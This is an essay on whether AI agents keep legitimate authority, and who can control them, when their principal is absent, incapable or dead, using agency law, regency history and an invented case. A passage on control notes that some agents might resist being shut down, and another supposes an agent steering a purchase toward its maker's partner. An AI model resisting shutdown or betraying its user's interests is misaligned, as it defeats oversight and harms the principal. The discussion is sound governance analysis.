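# Legitimacy and control when an AI system acts on behalf of an absent principal

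## What it means for an AI system to act for an absent principal

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions toward a goal without a person approving each one. The person it acts for is its principal. A principal can give an AI agent standing instructions, such as to pay the rent on the first of the month, answer routine mail, or sell shares if they fall below a certain price. The agent is meant to follow these instructions until they expire or someone with the right to change them does so. They remain in effect when the principal stops watching, so the agent can go on spending money and sending letters in the name of someone who is out of reach, too ill to decide anything, or dead.

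An AI agent acting for an absent principal raises a problem of legitimacy (does the agent still have any right to act?) and a problem of control (can anyone still steer it or stop it?). Either problem can occur without the other. For example, a nephew who knows the password may have full control over an agent that no longer has valid authority. An agent whose authority is properly documented may also be running with nobody in charge of it.

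The word "agent" also has an older meaning in law, that of someone who has agreed to act for another. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, warn against treating a software agent as the equivalent of a human one. Whether software can be an agent in the legal sense is a separate question, which the technical term "AI agent" does not settle.

### Personal agents in late 2026

Meta launched a personal AI agent called Muse on September 8, 2026. According to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), it can send email, book travel, fill out forms and negotiate, and Meta advertises that once a user has shared a goal, Muse "advances the work on its own." Six weeks later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million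 people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports from the same call that a quarter of those people use Muse daily, mostly for shopping, and that the average purchase is over $200. These are Meta's own figures. Because people can set up an agent and rarely use it, the roughly 2.5 million daily users are a better measure of how widely Muse has been adopted.

OpenAI's competing agents, called Dots, became cheaper in December. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reported that the minimum subscription needed to have one fell from $100 to $20 a month, and that Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through any accounts the user connects. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* presents them as assistants that take on "ongoing responsibilities," such as looking for new business leads as a user's company grows. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings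 its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, describes their selling point as work that continues after the user closes the app. For example, a user can give a Dot a standing instruction to watch the internet bill, and it will flag a price rise and look for a better deal.

Payments still need a person's approval. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises a security check for every purchase. According to Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card, and approves with a face or fingerprint scan. This would stop purchases for a user who was lost at sea, but not for a user with advanced dementia, whose fingerprint would still work. The check may not last, since Steele also notes that OpenAI expects users to delegate more of their purchasing over time.

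### Mrs Hale

An invented case makes the difficulties easier to see. Every name and number in it is an illustration.

Mrs Hale, 71, owns $4 million in investments and a printing firm with twelve employees. She connects an AI agent to her email, her bank and investment accounts, and the firm's books, and gives it three standing instructions: pay for her care, keep the firm open as long as it covers its costs, and give a local clinic $60,000 a year. The agent makes payments without her approving each one, which ChatGPT Wallet does not currently allow.

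While Mrs Hale is well, the AI agent pays the bills and orders the paper, and she reviews a summary at breakfast and occasionally changes something. Her yearly gift to the clinic equals 1.5 percent of her investments. If a market crash halved their value, the same gift would equal 3 percent, and she could decide whether to still give it.

### The right of control

Agency law governs people who act for others. The standard American account is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, an organization of judges, lawyers and scholars. It defines agency as arising when a principal shows assent to another person acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the other person agrees. According to a 2025 summary from the University of Oxford's law faculty, the agent gains the power to change the principal's legal position, for example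 by signing a contract. The relationship is also fiduciary, meaning the agent has a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for the principal's benefit.

Absence damages the principal's control over the agent. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) quote an official comment to the *Restatement*, which says that the right of control presupposes a principal who "retains the capacity throughout the relationship" to assess the agent's performance, give instructions, and end the relationship by revoking the agent's authority.

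In an example from the same article, a boss hands an assistant an urgent document at 3 p.m., says it must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning, and picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had authority to do so, because authority covers what an agent reasonably believes the principal wants, and the boss had mentioned urgency but not cost. Loose instructions are tolerable here because the boss is around to clarify them. A boss who finds $150 excessive will see the bill and tell the assistant, who will then know for next time. The boss can also replace an assistant who keeps overspending, which gives an assistant who wants to stay a reason to be careful.

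A present principal also gives some evidence that she still wants what she asked for. Mrs Hale does this each morning when she reads the summary and leaves the AI agent running. Her silence is evidence because she could have spoken. Once she cannot speak, it is no longer evidence, and the AI agent's claim to be doing what she wants rests entirely on what she wrote some time ago.

Under section 3.04 of the *Restatement*, which Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* reproduces, a person's capacity to be a principal depends on their condition when the agent acts, so a valid signature does not settle the question permanently. Mrs Hale was in good health on the day she set up her AI agent, but that does not by itself make her a principal, in the law's sense, two years later.

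### Inattentive, unreachable, incapable, dead

Principals can fail to supervise for quite different reasons, and each reason takes away something different.

| The principal is | Monitoring | Correction | Dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattentive | Possible, but neglected | Possible, often late | Possible at any time |
| Unreachable | None until contact returns | None until contact returns | The right survives, with no means of using it |
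| Incapable | May continue without understanding | Messages may still arrive, with doubtful authority | Doubtful; another person may have to act |
| Dead | None | None | Only other people can stop the AI agent |

If Mrs Hale is inattentive, she has stopped reading the summaries but could resume tomorrow. She is not strictly absent, because an absent principal *cannot* supervise, and she keeps all her rights and responsibility. The table includes inattention because it is hard to tell from the other conditions at a distance. An AI agent that has sent four messages and received no reply has the same data whether Mrs Hale has lost interest, is out of contact on a mountain or is in a coma.

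If the principal is unreachable, on a mountain or in a foreign jail, her mind and wishes are intact. She will probably come back, and she can then approve or disown what happened while she was away. The harm occurs in the meantime when, for example, a supplier fails and the firm needs a decision by Friday, but the only person entitled to make it can't be reached.

Incapacity, in law, is the inability to make a particular decision for oneself, so a person may be able to choose between two care homes but unable to judge an offer for a printing firm. An incapable principal often keeps communicating. Mrs Hale may still message her AI agent every day from home. If she tells it to double the clinic's money, the message may reflect a change of heart or be a symptom, or it may come from a visitor who has borrowed her tablet. Of all the conditions, this is the most likely to mislead software, because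 she can still send instructions after they have lost some or all of their authority. A system that treats her as absent only when her messages stop will miss her incapacity.

Death is simpler in principle, because an ordinary agent's authority ends automatically when the principal dies, as a teaching sheet from the UNC School of Government (2020) notes for North Carolina. But the program keeps running. Until somebody intervenes, Mrs Hale's AI agent can go on paying the clinic out of property that is passing to other people.

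These conditions also overlap, and one can lead to another. A stroke might make Mrs Hale unreachable for two days and incapable for five months, after which she might recover well enough to run her own household but not the firm. A judgement that she is absent, or that she is not, can be right in March and wrong by August.

### Regents, attorneys and guardians

Lawmakers and judges have dealt with absent principals for centuries, though always with a human stand-in. One example is regency, in which a regent exercises a monarch's powers, in the monarch's name, while the monarch cannot. Britain long passed a special Act each time a regent seemed likely to be needed, which worked badly if the monarch was already incapacitated. In 1811 George III was too ill to approve the bill that made his son regent, and Parliament had to arrange royal assent without him. The Regency Act 1937 set a permanent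 rule. It provides for a regent when the monarch is incapable through infirmity of mind or body, or is unavailable for some definite cause, and for lesser deputies, the counsellors of state, during trips abroad and milder illness. Regency separates the person from the job. Someone has to perform the functions of the crown whatever has happened to the king, somewhat as someone has to pay twelve employees their wages on Friday even if their employer is absent.

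Private people can use a power of attorney, a document that gives someone authority to act for the signer. That person is called the attorney but need not be a lawyer. An ordinary power depends on the signer's continuing capacity, so it can fail when the signer needs it most. A durable power of attorney survives incapacity, and a springing one starts only on a stated event, such as a doctor's finding that the signer can no longer manage money. Mrs Hale's standing instructions are much like a durable power, because in both a competent person decides in advance what should happen later. But a power of attorney gives authority to a person with legal duties, whom relatives can question and a court can hold to account.

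Incapacity law covers, among others, the many people who never signed anything. A court may appoint a guardian (the title varies by place) to make decisions that a person cannot make. Unlike an ordinary agent, whose principal remains in charge, a guardian decides in the person's place and so needs a standard to decide by. There are two main standards. Substituted judgment means deciding as the absent person would have decided. Best interests means deciding by what is good for the absent person, with their known wishes as one consideration. The two can lead to opposite decisions. If Mrs Hale's care becomes very expensive, a guardian using substituted judgment might go on paying the clinic because she always put it first, while a guardian using best interests might keep the $60,000 for nurses.

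### When the proxy is software

None of these rules had a computer program in view, and the differences are not all in one direction.

A human attorney ages along with the signer, and when one retires, falls ill or dies, somebody has to open the file and decide what happens next. An AI agent can run without such a review for as long as someone pays the subscription, and Mrs Hale's agent pays its own from her account. Unlike with a human attorney, the model behind it can also change while the agent looks the same. Forlini reports that in November OpenAI began routing some of the tasks given to Dots to models that use less computing power than its top one, and released two more models the same month. A principal who went into a coma in October could wake at Christmas to find the same mascot on the screen and a different model doing the work.

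Software can also run in several places at once. If someone copies an AI agent along with its instructions and credentials (the digital tokens that let it use an account), the two copies may each send the clinic $60,000, and stopping one will not stop the other.

Desai and Riedl also accept that AI agents might make mistakes at a greater rate and cost than human agents because they act so fast. The real mishaps they collected are small, such as a shopping bot paying $31.43 for a dozen eggs, but the same kind of error would do more harm if the agent had wider access. A human guardian who wrongly concluded that the printing firm no longer covered its costs would need weeks to close it, during which an employee or a banker would probably object. An AI agent with the firm's passwords could cancel the lease and the paper contracts in an afternoon, and a person who checked its work every Monday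 would find out too late.

AI agents differ most deeply from human agents in that the threat of punishment does not deter them. Human agents who exceed their authority can lose their pay or reputation, become personally liable for a deal, or go to prison, and much of agency law works through fear of these penalties. Software, as Desai and Riedl point out, is not aware of penalties in the way a person is. Any deterrent therefore has to target the company that runs the AI agent, the person who set it up, or whoever agreed to monitor it. Of these, Mrs Hale is in no condition to respond, and the company's terms of service will probably disclaim perfect operation.

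The company behind the AI agent may also have its own interests. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The AI agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys at $450 because the company has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. The commercial pressure is real. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, according to Osmonbekov, though that is not evidence that Muse steers anyone toward a worse price. An incapable principal cannot compare prices, as a present one could, and will never know that there was a cheaper offer.

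Desai and Riedl argue that an AI agent can also be easier to control than a human one. It works through other companies' systems, mostly through APIs, the interfaces that let one program request defined actions from another. These can enforce limits on the agent more firmly than the law can on a person. For example, if a bank's system were set to refuse any transfer above $5,000, it would refuse every one. Developers can also build an AI agent to report what it does with "little room to disobey," whereas a human agent has plenty. A relative managing an old woman's savings, for instance, can empty them without telling her. For an absent principal, the limits are more useful than the reports. The bank's limit holds whether or not Mrs Hale is awake, but the reports are useful only if somebody reads them, and the designers expected that person to be Mrs Hale.

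## Deciding who can authorize the AI system, and how

Mrs Hale cannot give her AI agent a power of attorney, because under the *Restatement* only a "person" can be a principal or an agent. A person is anyone or anything that can hold legal rights and owe legal duties, which includes human beings, governments and companies. The official commentary groups computer programs with animals and inanimate objects, as "instrumentalities" that people use to change their own legal position. Powell notes in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* that one case cited in the commentary treated a dog as a dangerous weapon in an armed robbery.

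The commentary qualifies its view of programs with the phrase "at present", which Powell thinks leaves room for change because the drafters had simple automated programs in mind. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, adds that the drafters relied on a single article from 2000 and ignored earlier scholars who disagreed. Even so, Kolt says the apparent consensus today is that an AI agent cannot be an agent in the legal sense.

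Statutes on powers of attorney reach the same result through their definitions. Utah Code's *Definitions for chapter* (2025) defines an agent as "a person granted authority to act for a principal". The definition also covers a person to whom an agent delegates authority, so a human agent cannot hand the role to software either. In England and Wales, Part 1 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005, *Persons who lack capacity*, requires an attorney to be an adult or, for property and financial matters only, a trust corporation (roughly, a company qualified to act as a trustee).

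Some legislatures have gone further. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids government entities from granting or recognizing legal personhood in AI. FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025) records an April 2026 Tennessee law that excludes AI from the meaning of "person" in the state's code.

The main disadvantage of these rules for an absent principal is that an AI agent cannot benefit from the law on durable powers of attorney, which can be generous. Under the *Iowa Uniform Power of Attorney Act*, a power is durable and takes effect immediately unless the document says otherwise. Utah's definition of incapacity includes being missing, in prison, or stuck abroad. But these statutes protect authority held by a person, so they do not cover standing instructions typed into an app, even if Mrs Hale wrote at the top that they should remain in force after a stroke.

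### Four ways round the rule

The simplest approach is to treat the AI agent as Mrs Hale's tool, as the *Restatement* does. She then doesn't need to grant it any authority, because its orders count as her own. This also protects sellers. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who notes that a principal is not liable for acts beyond an agent's actual or apparent authority. Treating software as a legal agent could therefore release users from responsibility when the software is hardest to predict. The drawback is that a tool can do no more than its user can. If Mrs Hale loses the capacity to make a contract, her software cannot supply it, and if a paper merchant deals with the software, the sale may be open to challenge.

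Giving a person power of attorney solves that problem. Suppose Mrs Hale signs a durable power of attorney in favor of her niece Ruth (also invented), and Ruth runs the AI agent as her tool. Ruth keeps her authority when Mrs Hale loses capacity. She owes the fiduciary duties, and a court can question her. The AI agent does not become her subagent, meaning someone an agent appoints to help with the principal's business. According to *Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, a subagent must be personally liable to the principal and must put the principal's interests before those of the agent who appointed it. Software doesn't meet these requirements because it has no assets to lose and its developer's instructions override its user's.

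This arrangement risks making Ruth the attorney in name only, while the software makes every decision. Mrs Hale should therefore state in the document that Ruth may use an AI agent, and for which tasks. Otherwise Ruth may have to argue later that using one was no different from using a spreadsheet.

A company could take Ruth's place. *Agents Aren't Agents* concludes that if anyone on the AI side is to be the legal agent, it must be the service provider, with full responsibility for what its software does. Providers have been reluctant to accept this, and the paper describes how they use arbitration clauses, class-action waivers and liability caps to limit their customers' remedies. A bank's trust department that licenses the software would be a better choice, because it already manages other people's money.

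Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, has proposed a stranger route, using a limited liability company (LLC), a business form whose owners, called members, have wide freedom to set its rules. A founder creates an LLC, signs an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a particular program decides, and then withdraws. If state law allows the company to continue without members, software then controls a legal person. Powell calls this indirect personhood and supports recognizing it, but concedes that it depends on each state's LLC statute, which the legislature can amend. In a state where a company can serve as attorney, such an LLC might in theory hold Mrs Hale's power of attorney.

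Lynn LoPucki, in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), agreed that software could lawfully control a company and argued that this was dangerous. Companies without human controllers would have their greatest advantage in crime, because fear of punishment restrains human controllers. Governments often cannot tell who controls the companies they charter, and a company can move from a state that tries to regulate it to one that does not. Mrs Hale would face a smaller version of this problem if the company overpaid the clinic for ten years. A court could order the company to pay compensation, but it might have no money, and it would have no director to disqualify and no owner to question.

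The law is unsettled on whether an AI system can run a company. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) lists four states that have banned AI personhood (Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee) and notes that their laws do not address whether a non-person can run a company. A bill introduced in the Ohio Legislature would bar AI systems from serving as company officers or directors.

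Legislatures could also create a new legal status for AI agents and a register of those that have it. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) surveys such proposals, including a limited legal personhood that would let AI agents make contracts and bear responsibility for their conduct. It adds that these proposals rely heavily on the common law and leave out civil, religious and customary legal systems.

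The AI Frontiers commentary calls the state bans premature. It argues that an AI agent with its own goals would need money or computing power to pursue them, so a court could influence it by threatening to take these away. It accepts that nobody yet knows whether this would work. For someone in Mrs Hale's position, this approach could backfire by creating a conflict of interest, the problem agency law exists to solve. Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who observes that a program designed to care about its own resources would have such a conflict whenever it worked for someone else.

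A more modest register would record which person is responsible for each AI agent, without making the agent a legal person. Utah's ban would probably not prevent this, because the state would be recording a human's responsibility. However, each agent would need a responsible human. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that treating an AI as someone's property and treating it as someone's ward both fail when nobody can identify a human sponsor, which may well happen after a principal dies.

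For now, Mrs Hale's best option is a human or corporate attorney who uses the AI agent. It is the only one of these arrangements in which her authority continues under existing law after she loses capacity and someone can be sued if things go wrong.

### What agency law can still teach

Kolt uses agency law as a guide to what goes wrong when one party acts for another, without asking whether it applies to AI agents. Much of it carries over to them. In one of Kolt's examples, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The user does not specify the platform, the customers or the permissible sales methods, so the AI agent has to use discretion, as a human agent would. A human agent must sometimes ask the principal for clarification. Kolt suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about their principals' goals so that they ask more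 often.

An absent principal cannot answer an AI agent's questions. An agent trained to be unsure of Mrs Hale's wishes would keep sending her questions while she lay in a coma. The grant of authority therefore has to name someone else who can answer, or specify what the agent should do while it is unsure.

Kolt also finds the duty of loyalty relevant. This duty spares a principal from listing every way an agent might take advantage of her. AI agents may have little self-interest, but for-profit companies build them, and Kolt concludes that the agents are not single-mindedly loyal to their users by default.

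The law on subagents also fits, but one exception could be applied too broadly. An agent can normally appoint a subagent only if it reasonably believes that the principal consents. The exception covers emergencies and other unforeseen circumstances in which the agent cannot reach the principal and must act to protect her interests. It is narrow when the principal is away for a weekend, but an agent can never reach a principal who is in a coma, so an AI agent that followed the rule loosely could go on recruiting other AI agents, or people, for as long as something seemed urgent. Mrs Hale should also decide in advance when her AI agent may appoint subagents.

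In Kolt's account, agency law works less well at controlling agents, which it traditionally does through incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Penalties don't deter software, and Kolt adds that incentives may not help because they address a lack of motivation, whereas AI agents often fail through lack of competence. For example, offering a commission would not improve an AI customer-service agent that gives out the wrong refund policy in an unfamiliar situation.

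AI agents are hard to monitor when they act very quickly or in ways that people find unintuitive. Other AI agents can help monitor them but may have the same faults. Enforcement often means dismissing the agent, which can be expensive once it runs something essential, and some agents might resist being shut down. Kolt therefore argues for new technical and legal infrastructure, including better ways to track AI agents and rules that divide liability among the people who design, operate and use them. In Mrs Hale's case, that means the incentives have to apply to Ruth and the provider.

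### What makes the grant legitimate

A grant of authority can be legally valid without deserving anyone's respect. Thomas Hobbes addressed the underlying question of who can give authority in chapter 16 of *Leviathan* (1651). He distinguished an actor, who speaks or acts for another, from the author, who owns those words and actions and so gives the actor authority. Hobbes thought that almost anything could have a representative. An overseer can act for a bridge, for example, but the bridge cannot authorize the overseer, so the authority must come from whoever owns or governs it. Similarly, a guardian may act for children or people who have lost their reason, but they do not own the guardian's actions unless they recover their reason and judge those actions reasonable. Until then, the authority comes from whoever has the right to govern them. Hobbes added that this is possible only under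 a civil government.

On this view, Mrs Hale is the author of the instructions she gave while she was well. If she has a stroke and something happens that those instructions do not cover, neither she nor the software can supply the missing authority. It has to come from Ruth, if the power of attorney extends that far, or from a court. In a few cases, the law also allows circumstances to create the authority. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) gives the example of agency of necessity, which does not depend on the principal's consent but arises only in narrow circumstances. Hobbes did not foresee software acting for a person. In his account, inanimate things are always represented by a human being and never represent anyone themselves.

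Hobbes cared mostly about how authority begins, partly because he was defending a sovereign whom subjects could not dismiss. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin, in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), called this an authorization view and contrasted it with an accountability view, on which a representative is someone who must eventually answer to the people represented. She thought both were too formal because they cover only the start or the end of the relationship, not what a representative should do in between. She argued that representing people means acting in their interests in a way that is responsive to them.

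Absence affects authorization, accountability and responsiveness unequally. Mrs Hale can authorize her AI agent before she falls ill, but while she is incapacitated, Ruth or a court must hold it to account for her. Responsiveness is the hardest to replace because it requires her to keep expressing wishes. A memberless LLC would do particularly badly by Pitkin's standards, since it could be flawlessly authorized and still have nobody to answer for what it did.

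*Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mateescu, 2026) applies similar ideas to AI agents and proposes five conditions for legitimate delegation: authorization, bounded scope, intelligible oversight, contestability, and the preservation of practical human capacities. These conditions are meant for a user who is still around, so each has to change if consent cannot be renewed.

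Mateescu holds that authorization must be specific and revisable. Accepting a platform's general terms is not enough, and users must remain able to suspend, modify or revoke what they have delegated. Mrs Hale can give specific authorization on the day she signs, but once she is incapacitated, the delegation remains revisable only if someone else has the power to revise it.

Bounded scope is least affected when the principal is unconscious, because a spending limit still applies. But Mateescu's examples of limits include situations that require fresh authorization, and the AI agent would be stuck in those if only Mrs Hale could give it. Such limits need a second person who can approve the action, and a safe default if that person does not reply.

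Intelligible oversight means users can reconstruct what the AI agent did, on what authority and for what purpose. Contestability means they can interrupt, revise or refuse its actions. Ruth can do both for Mrs Hale if she can access and understand the records and has a legal right to object. A log that made sense to Mrs Hale, who had run a printing firm for decades, might mean little to a niece who had never bought paper in bulk.

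Mateescu's last condition concerns the skills that people lose when they delegate too much. It applies to Ruth, though it seems out of place for Mrs Hale, whose stroke has damaged her judgment more than software could. If Ruth approves the AI agent's decisions for three years without making any herself, she may no longer be able to tell a good decision from a bad one, or to run the firm if the software fails.

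### George III and the missing assent

When a private person becomes incapacitated without having signed a document authorizing someone to act for them, a court can grant that authority. In the autumn of 1788, British politicians had to deal with the incapacity of George III, who was delirious. The courts acted in his name, and a bill to appoint a regent would need his assent.

Charles James Fox, the leader of the opposition, told the House of Commons on December 10 that the Prince of Wales had as clear a right to exercise royal power as if his father had died. He thought Parliament only had to declare when the prince should begin. William Pitt the Younger, the prime minister, replied that this was little short of treason to the constitution. He argued that the prince had no more right to the regency than any other subject, and that the Lords and Commons had to provide for the exercise of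 royal power on behalf of the nation.

Each man's theory suited his prospects. Fox expected the prince to bring him into office, so he argued from hereditary right, although he had spent years defending Parliament against the crown. Pitt expected to lose his job and wanted Parliament to be able to restrict the regent. The Commons backed Pitt by 268 votes to 204. The Irish parliament took a course closer to Fox's and invited the prince to assume royal power in Ireland. The king recovered in February 1789, before either plan could take effect.

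The obvious difficulty with Pitt's theory was that the Lords and the Commons could not make a law without the king. The Lord Chancellor kept the Great Seal, which authenticated documents issued in the king's name. Pitt proposed that the two Houses direct the Chancellor to apply it to a commission giving royal assent. Parliament adopted this method when the king became ill again in 1810. Hansard's *Commons Chamber* records that on February 5, 1811, members of the Commons went to the House of Lords and heard a commission under the Great Seal read out. The lords named in the commission then declared the king's assent to the Regency Bill.

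The contradiction is in the Act's opening sentence, which states that illness has interrupted the king's personal exercise of his authority and then that the king enacts what follows. The prince was to act "in the name and on the behalf of his Majesty", subject to certain limits, and his acts would have the same force as the king's own. Before starting, he had to swear in front of the Privy Council, the king's formal body of advisers, to carry out the office faithfully.

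The Great Seal, rather like a credential, made a document valid but could not show whether the king had wanted it. Mrs Hale's password has the same flaw. A relative who used it after her stroke to extend the AI agent's authority would be giving her consent without her, as Parliament gave the king's. Parliament had a better case than the relative would. The two Houses had their own claim to speak for the country, they debated and voted openly, and the prince who gained the power did not apply the seal himself. The king's assent was a fiction, but people could see who had made the decision. If Mrs Hale's family find after her stroke that she never signed a power of attorney, they should go to court, even if they can open all her accounts.

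An earlier Parliament had used a better method, asking the person in advance. Queen Anne's successor was likely to be abroad when she died, so the Regency Act 1706, reproduced in Heraldica's *Regency Acts, 1706 to 1953*, put seven senior officials in charge until the new monarch arrived. It also let the successor name others to join them while Anne was still alive. The successor had to sign and seal three copies of the list, one each for the successor's representative in Britain, the Archbishop of Canterbury and the Lord Chancellor. The successor could change the list at any time, and anyone who opened a copy too early faced severe penalties. If some copies went missing, one was enough. Anne died in August 1714, and George I, who had named a long list of dukes and earls, landed at Greenwich on September 18.

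### Signing

The lasting power of attorney, a form of durable power used in England and Wales, shows how much checking a legislature may want before someone hands over this kind of authority. According to *MCA s9 text*, a copy of section 9 of the Mental Capacity Act, the signer must be at least 18 and have capacity when signing, and the power does not exist until it is on the official register.

Schedule 1 to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires a certificate from an independent person for a power of attorney. The certifier must believe that the signer understands the document's purpose and the scope of the authority, that nobody is using fraud or undue pressure, and that nothing else prevents the power from being created. The attorney must state that he or she understands the duties involved, and someone other than the attorney must witness the signer's signature. According to the *Mental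 Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes*, the signer can also name people who must be told of any application to register the power, so that they have a chance to object. The notes also state that if a document breaks the rules, nobody can lawfully use it to make decisions for the signer.

Connecting an AI agent to a bank account involves almost none of this. Mrs Hale could add equivalent safeguards herself, in addition to any formalities her state requires for Ruth's power of attorney.

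| Safeguard | An equivalent for Mrs Hale |
|---|---|
| Capacity | A doctor or lawyer records on the day that she can explain what the AI agent may do with her money, the firm and the gift to the clinic |
| Independent certificate | Someone with no connection to Ruth, the clinic or the provider talks to her alone |
| Witness | A person watches her sign a printed copy of the standing instructions; a tap on a logged-in tablet does not count |
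| Attorney's statement | Ruth accepts her duties in writing, and the provider states which limits its software can enforce |
| Registration | Her bank can look up the signed document and check that it matches the AI agent's credential |

The certificate is the hardest of these to reproduce. A certifier can find out whether Mrs Hale understands what it means to trust a niece she has known for forty years, but it is much harder to tell whether she understands what software will do in situations that neither of them has seen. One solution is to hold a rehearsal before she signs. The AI agent could work through a dozen invented situations, such as a market crash or an offer for the printing firm, and she could say which of its decisions she would accept. The certifier would then have something concrete to ask her about, and Ruth would have a record of her answers.

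The document should also identify the AI agent precisely. *Agents Aren't Agents* describes four parties who shape what such a system does: the company that trains the model, the company that hosts it, the developer who adds instructions and tools, and the user. A document that authorizes "my AI assistant" doesn't identify most of them, so Mrs Hale's document should name the model and its version, the provider, the app and the account.

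If Mrs Hale names an exact version, her authorization could lapse within a year, perhaps just when she needs it, because providers replace their models often. Naming only the provider would avoid this, but she would be agreeing in advance to any model the company might substitute. Powers of attorney deal with a similar problem by naming a successor in case the first attorney dies or resigns. Mrs Hale could let Ruth approve a replacement model after running it through the same dozen situations and comparing its decisions with the ones Mrs Hale accepted. Until Ruth approved it, the new model could only pay for care and wages.

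Finally, a copy of the signed instructions should be kept outside any account that the AI agent, or anyone with the password, can edit. Mrs Hale could follow the example of 1706 and leave copies with her lawyer, her bank and Ruth.

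## Writing the standing instructions and their limits

Mrs Hale's three standing instructions are short and leave a lot out. The AI agent is to keep the printing firm open as long as it covers its costs, but she has not specified over what period. A firm that loses money every January and makes it back by Easter would close under a monthly test but not a yearly one. She could add a line about January, but the instructions would still not cover floods, strikes, bad debts or events she hasn't thought of.

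*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains this problem with the economics of contracts. A complete contract would set out what the agent must do, and what it earns, in every possible situation. People can't write one because some situations are unforeseen, some are too expensive to draft for, and some can't be described clearly enough for a court to check. Even an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday at $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. The paper argues that designers face the same limits when they write a reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's behavior, so mistakes in it are routine and largely unavoidable.

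Contracts between people work despite their gaps because law and custom fill them. In the paper's example, someone hires a worker to carry boxes across a room, and a vase later appears in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around it, knowing they would be blamed or made to pay for breaking it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks it over. An AI agent built on a current language model would probably avoid the vase, like the worker, because it has learned a great deal about human customs from text. But customs depend on the setting. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that breaking the vase may be fine if the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, but wrong if those patients consider the vase sacred.

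People also leave gaps in contracts on purpose, either because they expect to renegotiate once they know more or because they trust a third party, such as a judge, to supply the missing term. Mrs Hale cannot renegotiate while in a coma, so Ruth would have to fill any gap Mrs Hale left on purpose.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed why a school might pay teachers a fixed salary instead of rewarding test scores. A bonus for scores draws effort away from teaching that tests don't measure. The target "covers its costs" has the same weakness, since an AI agent could meet it for a year or two by skipping maintenance on the presses. Mrs Hale should state the purpose behind the target, which is to keep twelve people in work.

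### Powers the law withholds from proxies

Since nobody can list everything a proxy should do, lawmakers have often granted broad powers and then withheld a few. Section 4 of the *Regency Act 1937* withholds two powers from a regent, who cannot assent to a bill that changes the order of succession to the crown or to one that alters the Act securing Presbyterian government in the Church of Scotland. That Act was part of the terms on which Scotland entered its union with England.

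Parliament had set more limits in 1811. Under the Act that Hansard reproduces, the Prince of Wales could not create peers until February 1812 at the earliest. Until then, he also could not promise anyone a post that somebody else still held, and the king could end at will most of the offices and pensions the Prince granted in that time. The ban on assenting to changes in the succession, or in the Acts protecting the established churches, had no end date.

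The Act gives no reasons for these limits. If George III recovered, he could immediately dismiss an official or stop a pension, but he could not take back a hereditary peerage. Without the limits, he might have returned to a House of Lords that his son had filled with allies. Parliament also gave the queen the care of the king and the direction of most of his household, which kept the prince from controlling the people around his father.

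Counsellors of State, who stand in during a monarch's trips abroad and milder illnesses, have narrower powers than a modern regent. The monarch chooses which functions to delegate and can change or revoke the delegation. Counsellors cannot create peers, and they may dissolve Parliament only on the monarch's express instructions. In February 1974, the Queen Mother and Princess Margaret proclaimed a dissolution on the instructions of Elizabeth II. Similarly, according to Heraldica, the officials who would govern until Queen Anne's successor arrived could not dissolve Parliament without the new monarch's express direction. Any who agreed to alter the church settlement would be guilty of high treason.

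The 1937 Act does not bar a regent from creating peers or dissolving Parliament. The difference makes sense given how soon the principal could decide in person. Ministers can telephone a queen on tour, so they lose little by asking her. A king might remain incapable for nine years, as George III did, and the country could not go that long without an election. Mrs Hale could set her limits the same way, with a short list of permitted acts for a week on a mountain and a longer one for a lasting illness.

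American law applies a similar caution to private property. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act is a model law that states can adopt, and the South Dakota Legislature's bill *An Act to adopt the Uniform Power of Attorney Act* contains its main provisions. Under section 201, an attorney needs express authority in the document to make a gift, create or change a trust, change who will receive an asset on the principal's death, or delegate their authority. Even if Mrs Hale authorized Ruth "to do all acts that a principal could do", Ruth could not give Mrs Hale's money to the clinic. As a niece, Ruth also could not use an express power to benefit herself unless the document allowed it, because the Act exempts only ancestors, spouses and descendants from that restriction.

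The same general wording would, however, let Ruth sell or liquidate the printing firm. The drafters seem to have worried mostly about proxies giving wealth away, and a sale at a fair price leaves the principal as rich as before. But Mrs Hale cares about the firm itself, and the defaults would let Ruth close it but not pay the clinic, which is the reverse of what Mrs Hale wants. A bare power to make gifts wouldn't fully solve the problem of paying the clinic. Unless the document provides otherwise, the uniform Act ties such gifts to the federal gift-tax exclusion, an annual limit for each recipient that is far below $60,000, so Mrs Hale needs to state in the document the amount she wants paid.

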